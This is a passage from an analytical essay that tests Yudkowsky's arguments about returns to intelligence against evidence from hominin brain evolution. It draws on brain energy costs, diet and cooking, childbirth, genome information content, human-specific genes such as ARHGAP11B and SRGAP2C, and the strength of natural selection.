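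If better design caused the growth of hominin brains, the benefit curve must have been steeper than a logarithm. It could still have been sublinear, since a square root is steeper than a logarithm, and so are much flatter powers. Suppose the benefit rises as the work to the power 0.2, so that doubling the work adds only 15% to the benefit. Better design still enlarges the brain, but it takes a 256-fold improvement in design to make the brain four times as large. With a power of 0.8, a 41% improvement is enough. Nobody has measured how much design improved, so we can't tell from the fourfold growth which of these powers is closer to the truth.

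If the model's benefits and costs both rose linearly with brain size, a brain would be either not worth having or worth enlarging forever. A brain has a best size only if benefits eventually flatten or costs eventually steepen. The equilibrium from which Yudkowsky starts therefore requires some kind of diminishing return.

*B* also combines two links, from brain size to ability and from ability to offspring, so high returns in one can offset low returns in the other. If ability rises only as the logarithm of the work but fitness rises exponentially with ability, fitness can rise as the square root of the work. Even the logarithmic returns behind the "intelligence fizzle" are therefore compatible with brains that grow as their design improves.

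The last column of the table raises a different problem, which is that brain growth has at least three possible causes. With a square-root benefit, halving the fitness penalty of brain tissue quadruples brain size without any improvement in design. Doubling the value of all cognitive work, for example because the environment has become harder to survive in, has the same effect. The argument about design therefore needs some evidence that these other two were not the main causes.

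### What a larger brain costs

Energy use per neuron has probably not changed much. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that the brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. This supports the model's assumption that the burden of extra neurons grows linearly. At the published rate of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the usual neuron counts imply about 520 kilocalories a day for a human brain and 170 for a chimpanzee's.

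But *c* is measured in lost offspring, so it depends on how much those calories would otherwise contribute to reproduction. *c* falls if food becomes easier to get, other organs need less energy, or others help feed a mother's young. It rises if the food supply is unreliable, because an animal can't cut its brain's energy use during a famine without risking permanent damage.

Isler and van Schaik argue in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that most primates would benefit from being cleverer, so the species with large brains are mainly those that can meet the demands of having them. In their analysis, maximum life span, the stability of the diet through the year and the size of newborns together accounted for 79% of the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates. Adding group size and help with childcare raised this only to 82.5%.

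These figures don't cleanly separate the benefits of a large brain from its drawbacks. A species may live long because it has few predators, which gives the benefits of a large brain more time to outweigh the drawbacks, or because its large brain helps it avoid predators. A good diet may likewise come from a rich habitat or from clever foraging. Isler and van Schaik acknowledge both problems. Their results still make it hard to assume that the drawbacks stayed constant while hominin brains grew.

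The best-known proposal for how hominins got the energy for larger brains is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler published in 1995. They argued that a more digestible diet allowed the gut to shrink, and that the energy saved went to the brain. In their data from 18 species of monkeys and apes, larger brains were associated with smaller guts. Isler and van Schaik's group later looked for this pattern in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and rejected it as a general rule. They think it may still hold for the difference between humans and great apes.

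Experiments show that such a trade-off is at least possible. Guppies that researchers bred for larger brains had smaller guts and produced fewer young. For *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (2024), Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry to see whether greater investment in the brain left less for muscle and other organs. They estimated an effect of −0.41, in the predicted direction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23. They also couldn't measure the gut, which moves too much during a scan, so the study didn't test the original hypothesis.

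Humans also seem to have increased their total energy supply. Isler and van Schaik estimate that a chimpanzee weighing 39 to 50 kg uses 1,080 to 1,250 kilocalories a day at rest, and that a person with the same fat-free mass uses 1,230 to 1,500. The difference is 150 to 250 kilocalories, while the extra neurons in a human brain use about 350. On these figures, a faster metabolism would supply roughly half to two-thirds of the extra energy the larger brain needs, and using less energy elsewhere would supply the rest. The chimpanzee estimate comes from very few animals, most of them infants, so this split is only rough.

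### Cooking and other ways to eat more

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how many hours a day a hominin would have to eat to support its brain on raw food. They used the feeding hours and body masses of 11 living primates to estimate how many calories a primate of a given size takes in per hour. Hourly intake rises as body mass to the power 0.526, but the body's energy needs rise as mass to the power 0.75, so larger primates have to eat for more hours each day.

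Neurons also need energy, so feeding time limits brain and body size together. A primate that eats raw food for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs about 24 kg. At ten hours, which gorillas reach only in extreme conditions, the limit is 113 billion neurons in a 64 kg body. *Homo erectus* would have needed more than eight hours a day, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that this was impractical and that *Homo erectus* probably escaped the limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

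By their formula, a 65 kg primate gets about 230 kilocalories from an hour of eating. It would have to eat for another hour and a half a day to support a human number of neurons instead of a chimpanzee's. That is a substantial amount of extra time, but the formula isn't accurate enough to show that it was prohibitive. It predicts 8.8 hours of feeding for gorillas, an hour more than the average that field researchers have observed.

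Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that the formula describes animals that live mostly on leaves and fruit. A hominin who ate meat might have obtained far more energy per hour. They calculate that at 500 kilocalories an hour, a 70 kg human could support 100 billion neurons by foraging for five or six hours a day. They also point out that hominin brains were growing long before the first clear evidence of controlled fire, which is about 790,000 years old. In their experiment, mice that ate cooked beef for four days got no more energy from it than mice that ate it raw.

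The experiment covers only one food, in an animal that isn't a primate, and a lack of ancient hearths is weak evidence because few traces of fire survive so long. But the objection about meat is strong. National Geographic made a similar point in its report on the 2012 study, which doesn't show whether the energy for a larger brain came from cooking or from a move to animal fat and protein. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* proposes another alternative, that hominins ate fermented food.

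Each of these diets would have made brain tissue easier to support, so the choice between them matters little for the argument about returns. Going from 230 to 500 kilocalories an hour reduces the foraging time each neuron requires by a factor of 2.2. If foraging time were the only drawback of a larger brain and the benefit grew with the square root of brain size, the best brain size would grow almost fivefold with no change in design. With a logarithmic benefit, it would still more than double. The figure of 500 is assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows that a plausible change in diet could account for much of the growth.

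Yudkowsky could reply that hominins got better food by thinking. Hunting, toolmaking and cooking all take skill, and the calories an animal gains through skill are a benefit of its brain, not an outside change that made the brain easier to feed. This reply is fair for cooking, but less so for changes that would also have helped an ape, such as more carcasses to scavenge. The archaeological record seldom shows which kind of change came first.

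### Childhood and birth

*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* combines brain scans with measurements of glucose use and finds that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of its total daily energy needs. From infancy to puberty, the body grows most slowly when the brain uses the most glucose. Human children therefore seem to meet their brains' energy needs partly by growing slowly, which delays the age at which they can have children.

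According to *The Expensive Brain*, mammals with relatively large brains also have fewer young each year than their smaller-brained relatives, except in some carnivores where other adults help to feed the young. Isler and van Schaik describe a "gray ceiling", a brain size above which a species breeds too slowly to recover from disasters. They tentatively put it at 600 to 700 cm³ for apes that raise their young without help. *Homo habilis* brains were close to that size, and *Homo erectus* brains were well above it.

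They suggest that hominins passed the ceiling on brain size by sharing food and childcare. A few hunters can't eat a large animal in one sitting, so hunting together would have led to sharing, and some of the meat would have reached mothers and children. Some small-brained primates also raise their young cooperatively, so this change needn't have required unusual intelligence. In that case, it would be a true reduction in the burden of a large brain, and signs of it date from about when brain growth sped up.

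But help alone doesn't enlarge brains. Non-human primates that share childcare have smaller brains than those that don't, because they use the help to breed faster. Isler and van Schaik attribute this to the kind of help they get, which is mostly carrying infants rather than feeding them. Even so, this exception shows that easier childcare leads to larger brains only where extra thinking is worth more than extra young.

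Birth could limit brain size much more sharply. According to the traditional "obstetrical dilemma" account, walking upright required a narrow pelvis while larger brains required a wide birth canal, and babies came to be born early and helpless as a compromise. If this is right, the size of the human head is weak evidence about the value of a still larger brain. Yudkowsky accepts that difficult births could explain why no people have triple-sized heads, even if such heads would make them superintelligent.

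*The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson 2016) collects evidence against the traditional account. Human pregnancies last about 38 weeks, compared with 32 to 34 in chimpanzees, and are longer than expected for a primate of our size, so babies aren't born especially early. No one has shown that a wider pelvis would make walking inefficient. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth has proposed that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. If so, this limit too would come from energy supply, and better food might relax it.

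Whatever sets the time of birth limits adult brain size only indirectly. A newborn's brain is about 400 cm³, less than a third of its adult size, so adult brains could become larger through more growth after birth. That would make childhood longer or more demanding, but it wouldn't require a larger birth canal.

### Neanderthals and shrinking brains

Yudkowsky uses Neanderthals to check whether the difficulty of birth limited human brain size. Their brains were slightly larger than those of living people, and some people today have unusually large heads and mothers who survived giving birth to them. He concludes that there hasn't been strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolution. Ice Age *Homo sapiens* are better evidence than Neanderthals because they were our own species and their brains averaged more than 1,400 cm³. If they could give birth to children who grew brains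 that large, birth probably doesn't explain why brains are smaller now.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that the fitness return on cognition may have levelled off. Improvements in design would then shrink the brain instead of enlarging it, as in the last two rows of the table. People needn't have become less intelligent, because a smaller, better-designed brain could do at least as much work as before.

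A reader of the 2013 report objected online that this reasoning is circular. Nobody has measured how many more children better thinkers had in the Stone Age, so the claim that the fitness return levelled off is based on brain size, which it is also meant to explain.

One can assume that brains are near their best size and then work out what the returns must have been, so the inference isn't strictly circular. An economist may similarly infer how much people value a product from how much they buy at a known price. But nobody has an independent measure of the biological burden of brain tissue, the quality of its design or the value of thinking. Yudkowsky can infer that returns were still high if brains grow and that they have levelled off if brains shrink, so no change in brain size could count against the method.

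Brains can also shrink for reasons other than better design. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that two groups of rodents have smaller brains high in the mountains than at lower elevations, which is expected if brain tissue is harder to support there. *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication* (Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the brain's energy demands may partly explain why domestic animals typically have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

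If human brains did shrink by 10%, as some researchers think, a small change would be enough to explain it. With a square-root benefit, the best brain size falls by 10% when the fitness lost to each gram of brain tissue rises by about 5%, or when thinking becomes about 5% less valuable. The second possibility fits DeSilva's suggestion that people in complex societies could rely on one another's knowledge. Neither explanation requires a change in how much a larger brain adds to ability.

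### When a small advantage wins a large prize

Better cognition can greatly increase fitness even where a larger brain improves cognition only slightly. Yudkowsky notes that a contest between two humans is much more likely than one between two scorpions to depend on who has the better brain, and much less likely to depend on armour. He argues that as hominins did more with their brains, more of their competition would have depended on thinking. In such a contest, a competitor who thinks only slightly better than a rival can win the whole prize.

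Suppose ability rises only as the tenth root of brain size, so that doubling the brain adds just 7% to ability. Suppose also that when two rivals compete for food or a mate, the odds of winning rise as the tenth power of the ratio of their abilities. A rival with twice the other's brain size then has two-to-one odds of winning. The odds of winning therefore rise linearly with relative brain size, even though ability rises much less than linearly.

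If both rivals double their brain size, their odds are even again, but both have to feed twice as much brain tissue. Selection can therefore enlarge brains throughout a population without giving the average member more offspring. A better brain design that everyone shares also leaves the odds unchanged. In this kind of contest, the best brain size depends on the value of the prize, how much food brain tissue needs and how much a small advantage matters, but not on how good the shared design is. In such a contest, we could not infer from brain growth whether better design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

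Mate choice can have the same effect. If people prefer the most entertaining or inventive partner available, slightly wittier people can have many more children, even if wit doesn't help them find food. The peacock's tail is the standard example of such a preference greatly enlarging a burdensome trait with little practical use.

Caring for infants may be another source of high returns to intelligence. Nelson describes a model by the psychologists Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd in which larger brains require earlier birth, earlier birth produces more helpless babies, and helpless babies survive only if their parents are clever. Each increase in brain size then makes the next one more valuable. Nelson objects that the same model also allows evolution in the opposite direction, towards smaller brains and longer pregnancies. A population that started with the brain size of *Sahelanthropus*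 and a 34-week pregnancy would be about equally likely to evolve in either direction. The model also depends on a disputed link between large brains and early birth.

None of this shows that rivalry or runaway selection was the main cause of brain growth. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, human-sized brains evolve without social competition if success in getting food depends steeply on skill. But a steep reward for skill, like a contest, can make a large brain worthwhile even when each addition to it improves skill only slightly.

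### Benefits to individuals and to species

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence has much survival value. He challenges the common assumption that it is obviously valuable and that engineers should therefore try to build it into machines. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has invented several ways to destroy itself, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. Studies of mass extinctions list small bodies, flexible diets and wide geographic ranges among the traits that helped animals survive, but not intelligence.

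Klotz distinguishes the fitness of individuals from the persistence of species, and the evidence suggests that larger brains help the first but harm the second. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. But larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. The Irish elk may be a similar case. Its huge antlers helped males compete, but the burden of growing and carrying them may have left the species less able to cope when its environment changed.

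The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair because it sets a whole group of related species against a single young species. Primates as a group have lasted more than 55 million years. The record of mass extinctions also includes no animal clever enough to foresee or prepare for a disaster, as Klotz concedes.

His distinction still limits what we can infer from the growth of hominin brains. Natural selection mostly favours traits that help individuals leave more descendants than their neighbours, whether or not those traits help the species last. So brains could have grown for three million years because slightly cleverer hominins left more descendants than their neighbours, while the species as a whole gained little or became more fragile.

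## What changed in the genome

The human genome has about 3.12 billion letters. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete genomes of six ape species, with 3.14 billion letters in the chimpanzee and 3.55 billion in the gorilla. Genome length therefore can't explain why humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, and if it determined intelligence, gorillas would be cleverer than both.

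### Length, function and information

The amount of DNA in one set of an organism's chromosomes, called its C-value, has little to do with how complex the organism is. Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, and a small fern from New Caledonia has about 50 times as much. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*).

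Most of the extra DNA is repetitive. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, may multiply for millions of years. Plants also sometimes inherit whole extra sets of chromosomes. Copying this DNA takes energy, but in many species the burden is too slight for natural selection to remove the extra DNA, and some lineages lose it very slowly.

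The same thing happens on a smaller scale in apes. Yoo and colleagues found that repeats make up more than half of the non-sex chromosomes in every species they sequenced. The gorilla's genome is about 390 million letters longer than the Bornean orangutan's. Some 300 million of those extra letters are satellite DNA, in which a sequence repeats many times in a row, and researchers don't think these repeats make gorillas more intelligent than orangutans.

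Functional sequence and information are more relevant than genome length. Functional sequence is the part of the genome whose letters affect the animal. Information is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify a sequence. A second copy of a gene may add thousands of letters but very little information, because "repeat that gene here" describes it completely. Random letters hold the maximum information, two bits each, but do nothing for the animal.

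At two bits per letter, the human genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much less than that has changed since our line split from the chimpanzee's. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2% of the letters that researchers can match up one to one, or 37 million letters. Both lines have changed since the split, so about half of these changes, or 19 million, happened on ours. They are about 170 letters apart on average, so recording each one takes about 9 bits for its position, plus 1.6 bits for the new letter. Recording all of them takes about 24 megabytes.

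Most of these changes had no effect. Most estimates of the functional share of the genome based on how much of it evolution has preserved fall between 5 and 15%. If a tenth of the changes fell in functional sequence, those changes amount to about 2.4 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. This is probably too high for the changes that affected thinking, since harmful changes to functional sequence rarely spread, and much of that sequence is involved in building livers, skin and immune cells. However, the figure excludes insertions, deletions and duplications.

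| What it describes | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome, at most | 6.2 billion | 775 |
| Single-letter changes on the human line | 190 million | 24 |
| A tenth of those changes | 19 million | 2.4 |
| Every connection in a human brain | 3.7 million billion | 460 million |

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador's estimate, in the last row of the table, assumes 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 100 trillion synapses would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold.

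Only a very small nervous system could have its full wiring diagram in its genes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, arranged in nearly the same way in every worm of an inbred strain. Recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

The genome is too small to list every connection in a larger brain, a mismatch Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". Instead, it specifies rules for growing connections and for how experience will later change them. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

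A brain can grow fourfold without any more DNA, because a rule for building a patch of cortex doesn't get longer when an embryo applies it four times as often. If genes instead listed every connection, four times as many neurons would need at least four times as much DNA for wiring. We should expect genome length to stay about the same whether the returns on a larger brain are high or low, so its constancy isn't evidence for either.

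*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) tested how much useful wiring a short description can produce. An artificial neural network with about 600,000 connection strengths learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the first network and calculated how strongly they should connect. The team alternated between training the two networks so that the first learned wiring the second could describe.

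At 322-fold compression, the wiring that the small network produced recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 10% for random wiring. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%.

A human genome would need to compress the brain's wiring hundreds of times more than this, but it doesn't have to specify every connection, because experience and chance determine many of them. The compressed wiring was also quite specialised. Starting from the wiring for digits slightly slowed a network that was learning to recognise clothes. But Shuvaev and colleagues found that compressed wiring helped a larger network learn to read house numbers when the wiring came from the first layers of a network trained on pictures of things such as cats and aeroplanes.

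### What happened to the 1% figure

The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees differ by about 1% leaves out the DNA that researchers can't match between the two species. Using complete genomes, Yoo and colleagues found that in comparisons between apes, 12.5 to 27.3% of a genome either failed to align with the other or had no simple one-to-one match in it. Penn State's announcement, *Complete genome sequences of six ape species unveiled* (2025), describes the differences among apes as greater than scientists originally thought.

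But "at least 12.5% different" shouldn't replace "1% different", because the two figures measure different things. If one species has 1,000 copies of a repeat and another has 1,500, then 500 copies have no match, even if every copy is identical. Some gaps also arise because repetitive DNA is hard to align. When Yoo and colleagues compared the two sets of chromosomes that a single gorilla had inherited from its parents, 13.8% of the sequence had no match, which doesn't mean that the parents' biology differed by 14%.

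The average ape lineage has about 327 million DNA letters in regions whose structure differs from that of other apes. If the human lineage has a similar amount, these regions could hold at most another 82 megabytes of information, and probably far less because much of the sequence is copied.

The complete genomes are more useful for studying those copies. Older methods read DNA in short fragments, which made it very hard to tell nearly identical genes apart. Several leading candidates for genes that changed the human brain are recent copies of older genes, and they lie in the regions those methods handled worst. Karol Pál, a member of the sequencing team, told Penn State that newly found genes might partly explain traits such as human intelligence. This still needs to be tested, because a gene's presence in one species doesn't show what it does in the brain.

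### Genes that add neurons

The neurons of the cortex come from progenitor cells that divide in the fetal brain. A progenitor can make more progenitors or start to make neurons, so a small delay in switching can have a large effect. If the progenitors double in number each round, one extra round doubles the number of neurons they can eventually make. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory that a few genetic changes enlarged every mental capacity at once depends on genes that work this way.

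*NOTCH2NL* is a family of incomplete copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene that cells use to influence their neighbours' development. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 similar copies in other apes. Only humans seem to make a stable protein from theirs, because the human copies have lost four letters of DNA that otherwise prevent it. The paper dates the protein-coding copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago. This fits the start of hominid brain growth, but a range that wide would fit many other events too.

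Experiments consistently show that the protein keeps progenitors dividing for longer, but the results differ on which progenitors it affects. In the mouse experiment reported in *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors*, one version increased the number of dividing basal progenitors, which sit away from the brain's fluid-filled centre. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* contrasts this with another team's finding that a second version, *NOTCH2NLB*, kept more cells dividing near the centre but did not affect basal progenitors.

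Researchers have also used organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that deleting *NOTCH2NL* from human organoids makes them smaller and causes their cells to mature too early. *The Control of Cortical Folding* reports that people who lack the part of chromosome 1 containing the *NOTCH2NL* genes tend to have small heads, while people with an extra copy tend to have large ones. This is weaker evidence, because that part of the chromosome also contains other genes.

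More of the protein doesn't always seem to be better. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* concludes that these genes have been evolving to produce less of it. People also differ in which versions they have. Real and colleagues found *NOTCH2NLB* in only 46 of 69 sets of human chromosomes, and in the other 23 a copy of the nearly identical *NOTCH2NLA* had replaced it. If people inherit the two kinds of set at random, about one person in nine has no *NOTCH2NLB* at all, so that version can hardly be essential for human thought.

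The evidence for *ARHGAP11B* is more direct because researchers have manipulated it in both human and chimpanzee organoids. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, and that blocking its protein in human organoids reduced theirs to the chimpanzee level. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) put the gene into ferrets, whose brains are folded like ours. With it, the ferrets' brains made neurons for longer and ended up with more of them in the upper layers of the cortex.

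*ARHGAP11B*, which can double the basal progenitors in a chimpanzee organoid, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Marta Florio and colleagues reported in 2016 that a later change to a single letter gave its protein a new ending, and that the gene's effect on progenitors depends on this change. Specifying the copy and the later change takes about 130 bits, or 16 bytes. Each of three positions (where the copied stretch begins, where it ends and where the copy goes) takes about 32 bits, and the changed letter takes about 33.

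Humans have perhaps twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but organoid experiments don't show that this one gene accounts for the whole difference. Organoids reproduce only the early stages of brain development, and the final number of neurons also depends on how often each progenitor divides and how many cells survive. The gene copy is also about two million years older than the main growth of hominin brains, so either the crucial letter changed much later, or other changes had to occur before the gene could enlarge the brain.

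### Wiring, timing and switches

*SRGAP2C*, a partial copy of a gene called *SRGAP2*, mainly affects the connections between neurons. It arose about 2.4 million years ago, and its protein blocks that of the original gene. Franck Polleux's group found in 2012 that when mouse neurons make the human protein, their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most synapses form, mature more slowly and end up more densely packed. Slow maturation is also typical of human neurons.

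In 2021 the same group reported that mice with *SRGAP2C* throughout the cortex had more connections between cortical neurons, both nearby and distant. The mice were also better at learning to tell sensations apart in a task that relies on the cortex. Few experiments have improved an animal's learning with a human genetic change, and this one did so by changing how neurons connect. The result shows that a simple mutation can improve brain design, though we can't infer much from a mouse task about how much the gene added to human ability.

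Other candidates are regions of DNA that switch genes on and off. Human accelerated regions are stretches that stayed almost the same throughout mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in humans. One of them, *HARE5*, controls a gene that affects how fast progenitors divide. In 2015 Debra Silver's group gave some mice the human version and others the chimpanzee version, both of which increased that gene's activity. The mice with the human version grew a cortex about 12% larger.

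*Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,596 regions that changed fastest on the human line, whether or not they had been stable before. They cover about 0.05% of the genome. Each has at least 29 changes within 500 letters of DNA, where the average rate would give about three. Some can switch genes on in the developing brain, and others can do so in heart muscle.

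Fast change in a region is not by itself evidence that the region contributed to human intelligence. These regions tend to be in parts of the genome that mutate unusually often, although Luo and colleagues also find signs that natural selection favoured some of the changes. The same search found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos, more than in humans. To show that a region contributed to human intelligence, researchers would have to find out which genes it controls and how its changes affect the brain.

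### TKTL1 and the difference from Neanderthals

All these candidates concern the difference between humans and apes. Far fewer changes separate living people from Neanderthals. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* counts just under 100 changes to the amino acids in proteins and about 30,000 elsewhere in the genome, including only those that all or nearly all living people share.

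The best-known of these is a change to one amino acid in the protein encoded by the gene *TKTL1*. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the modern and archaic versions in animal brains and human organoids, and reported that the modern one produced more progenitor cells and neurons. They suggested that it helped expand the frontal lobe. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so *TKTL1* could at most explain a difference in how neurons were distributed, not the fourfold growth in brain size.

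*Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) found 62 people with the archaic version of the gene among about 450,000 UK Biobank participants. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes were mostly in the middle half of the range for 2,145 comparable people. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men with the archaic version have no modern copy to compensate, yet four of nine such men had a university degree.

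Molz and colleagues acknowledge that samples this small can rule out only large effects. But Pinson's experiments had suggested a large effect, and if the archaic version severely reduced neuron production in the frontal lobe, at least some carriers should have stood out. The study is also a reason for caution about the other genes. A striking result in an organoid or a ferret may not carry over to an adult human brain, and researchers can't check this the same way for a gene that every living person has.

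Most of the well-tested candidates add neurons, and only *SRGAP2C* has strong evidence of an effect on wiring. This may partly reflect what is easy to measure, since researchers can count progenitors in an organoid but can't use it to test whether a change improves thinking. The two kinds of change also overlap. *ARHGAP11B* adds neurons mainly to the upper layers of the ferret cortex, and in mammals these layers send many of the connections between cortical areas.

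The genetic evidence partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute about size and design. Yudkowsky argued that enlargement alone would have been quick, and a few copied genes do seem able to increase the number of neurons considerably. Hawkins argued that brains grew too fast for their circuits to change deeply. But when genes specify rules for wiring, one mutation can alter connections throughout the cortex, as *SRGAP2C* does in mice, so the small number of genetic changes can't show that design quality stayed the same.

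### Goetz's argument from genetic information

In 2009 Phil Goetz, a participant in the online debate about AI, used genomes to argue that intelligence rises faster than linearly with genetic information. He reasoned that an organism with half as much genetic information as a human is a bacterium, and one with 95 to 99% as much is a chimpanzee. If a bacterium has almost no intelligence and a chimpanzee has far less than a human, then the last few per cent of the information added more intelligence than all the rest.

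The argument needs percentages that measure amounts of genetic information, but the figure for chimpanzees is the share of letters that match ours. A chimpanzee's genome is as long as a human's, and the chimpanzee line has accumulated about as many changes since the split. The argument's reasoning would also imply that humans have 99% of a chimpanzee's genetic information, and that the missing 1% shows explosive returns in whatever chimpanzees do better, such as climbing trees.

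A half is also too high a figure for the amount of information in a bacterial genome relative to ours. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, which is 0.15% of the length of the human genome, or 1.5% of its functional sequence if that is a tenth of the total. Counting genes gives about a fifth. These measures put the bacterium at different points on the curve, all well below a half. Most of the genetic information we share with chimpanzees, and nearly all that we share with bacteria, is for running a cell or building a body. To plot intelligence against information about thinking, Goetz would need to know which letters affect thinking, and nobody knows that.

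Even with perfect measurements, the argument would lead us to overestimate the importance of the last change. A ten-digit combination lock opens only when the tenth correct digit is entered, but that digit is no more important than the others, and any of them would have looked decisive if it had come last. Likewise, the changes that made us human, such as the gain of *SRGAP2C*, worked only because our ancestors already had a primate's cortex, eyes and hands.

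A weaker version of the claim is still true, namely that a small amount of new genetic information was enough to turn an ape's genome into a human one. Zador similarly argues that the mouse may be only a small step from human intelligence, because the neocortex was already in place some 100 million years ago and there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle.

But a change that takes little information to describe may still be hard to find. A random 20-character password holds about 130 bits, as much as the description of *ARHGAP11B*, and nobody could guess it. Evolution's task is easier than guessing a password, because natural selection can keep partial successes and many different mutations might have helped. The amount of searching it took to produce a human brain depends on how many mutations failed for each one that succeeded, and comparing the resulting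 genomes doesn't show how many failed.

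## How much selection it took

Neither fossils nor genomes record the mutations that failed, so the difficulty of evolving a human brain has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to estimate how much natural selection it took in total. If later gains in ability needed far more selection than earlier ones, returns to selection were diminishing.

Yudkowsky argues that minds did not become steeply harder to improve during hominid evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If improvement had become steeply harder, the second step should have taken much longer than the first, but it took little more than half as long. He acknowledges that anyone can pick three fossils with almost any spacing, and that the dates matter only if the two steps were about equally large. He responds, in what he describes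 as hand-waving, that throat anatomy, tools and campfires seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. He thinks a graph of brain size over time looks the same.

### Years are a poor measure of selection

Suppose two people breed dogs for cleverness. The first breeds from the top tenth of each generation, and the second from the top nine-tenths. The first breeder's parent dogs score on average 1.75 standard deviations above their generation's mean, and the second's only 0.195. Biologists call this gap the selection differential. The first breeder applies as much selection in ten generations as the second does in ninety, so the number of years each has spent is a poor measure of how hard the dogs were to improve.

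If the two steps in hominin evolution were equal gains in ability, Yudkowsky's dates imply that they took equal amounts of selection only if selection was about 1.8 times as strong in the later period. If it was ten times as strong, the later step took 5.6 times as much selection, and returns were diminishing sharply. A fairly small change in the strength of selection is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion about returns, and we can't tell from the fossils' dates whether selection changed that much.

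Yudkowsky thought that even if selection on brains had become a thousand times stronger, there would be little room for diminishing returns. He argued that a great deal of selection on the human brain would imply a huge gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, rather than a small gain from each unit of selection. In support, he also cited the absence of rival species and the way genes spread.

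### The missing rivals

The first argument is that if returns to selection diminished strongly, the leading species would slow down and others would nearly catch up. Yudkowsky's example is language. If full grammar took far more selection to evolve than protolanguage (simpler speech without grammar), chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage while hominins were still evolving grammar. He adds that millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest.

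Diminishing returns narrow the gap between lineages. If ability rises as the square root of cumulative selection, a lineage with 100 units of selection has an ability of 10 and one with 25 units has an ability of 5, so a fourfold gap in selection becomes a twofold gap in ability. But a lineage under little or no selection for ability won't catch up, however slowly the leader advances. Chimpanzees' brains are about the size of the earliest hominins', which suggests that their lineage has been under little net selection for larger brains since the split.

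A rival did appear in another lineage under similar selection, the Neanderthals. Their brains were as large as ours, they had been evolving separately for several hundred thousand years, and Puschel and colleagues found that brain size increased within both species. So until about 40,000 years ago, our species had at least one competitor of the kind we would expect if returns to intelligence were diminishing. Yudkowsky could reply that Neanderthals shared most of their evolution with us, so they tell us only about the last stretch. That is fair, but then the argument from absent rivals depends on how distantly related to us a species must be to count as a rival.

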